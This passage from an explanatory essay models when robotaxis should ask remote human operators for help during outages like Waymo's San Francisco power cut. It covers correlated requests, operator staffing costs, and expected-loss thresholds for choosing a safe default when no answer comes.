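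If the cars asked independently, once an hour on average, the hourly total would rarely be far from 1,000, because cars that asked more often would be offset by cars that asked less. A power cut gives all of them the same reason to ask, so their requests become *correlated* and a large fleet no longer keeps the total steady. A developer learns almost nothing about this risk by measuring the average number of requests on ordinary days.

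Hiring enough operators to answer all 10,000 requests would be expensive, because it would take 334 of them and most would have little to do on other days. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

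But correlated questions can also have the same answer. If learning that the power is out is worth 0.01 to one car, telling 800 cars is worth 8, so this message should go ahead of any single car's request. Waymo's new region marker works this way. It can't show whether a particular intersection is clear, though, and cars may need help in a certain order. Stanford CIS, a law school research center, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote assistance handles each car independently.

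### A default for when nobody answers

Even the best budgeted rule leaves most of the 10,000 requests unanswered, so a deference rule has to include a *safe default*, an action for the agent to take when no mentor responds. Let r be the probability that an answer arrives in time and D the expected loss from the default. The expected loss from asking is then

rM + (1 − r)D + c,

and the agent should ask only if this is below T.

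Suppose a car at a dark light has a T of 0.10 if it proceeds on its own judgment, an operator would reduce this to 0.02, and asking costs 0.01. These are invented losses for three defaults:

| If no answer comes | D | The car should ask if the chance of an answer is above |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the intersection | 0.30 | 75% |
| Pull over | 0.12 | 30% |
| Proceed as at a four-way stop | 0.10 | 12.5% |

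If operators answer every request, the car should ask for help regardless of its default action, but if they answer only 12%, it shouldn't ask at all. Between those rates, a car with a better default action can ask more often because it loses less when nobody answers.

Even when a car's default is to stand still, D can be very large, for example if the car blocks a fire truck. The right default also depends on where the car is when it requests help. Half a block before the intersection it can still pull over, but once it is in the intersection it may have nowhere safe to go.
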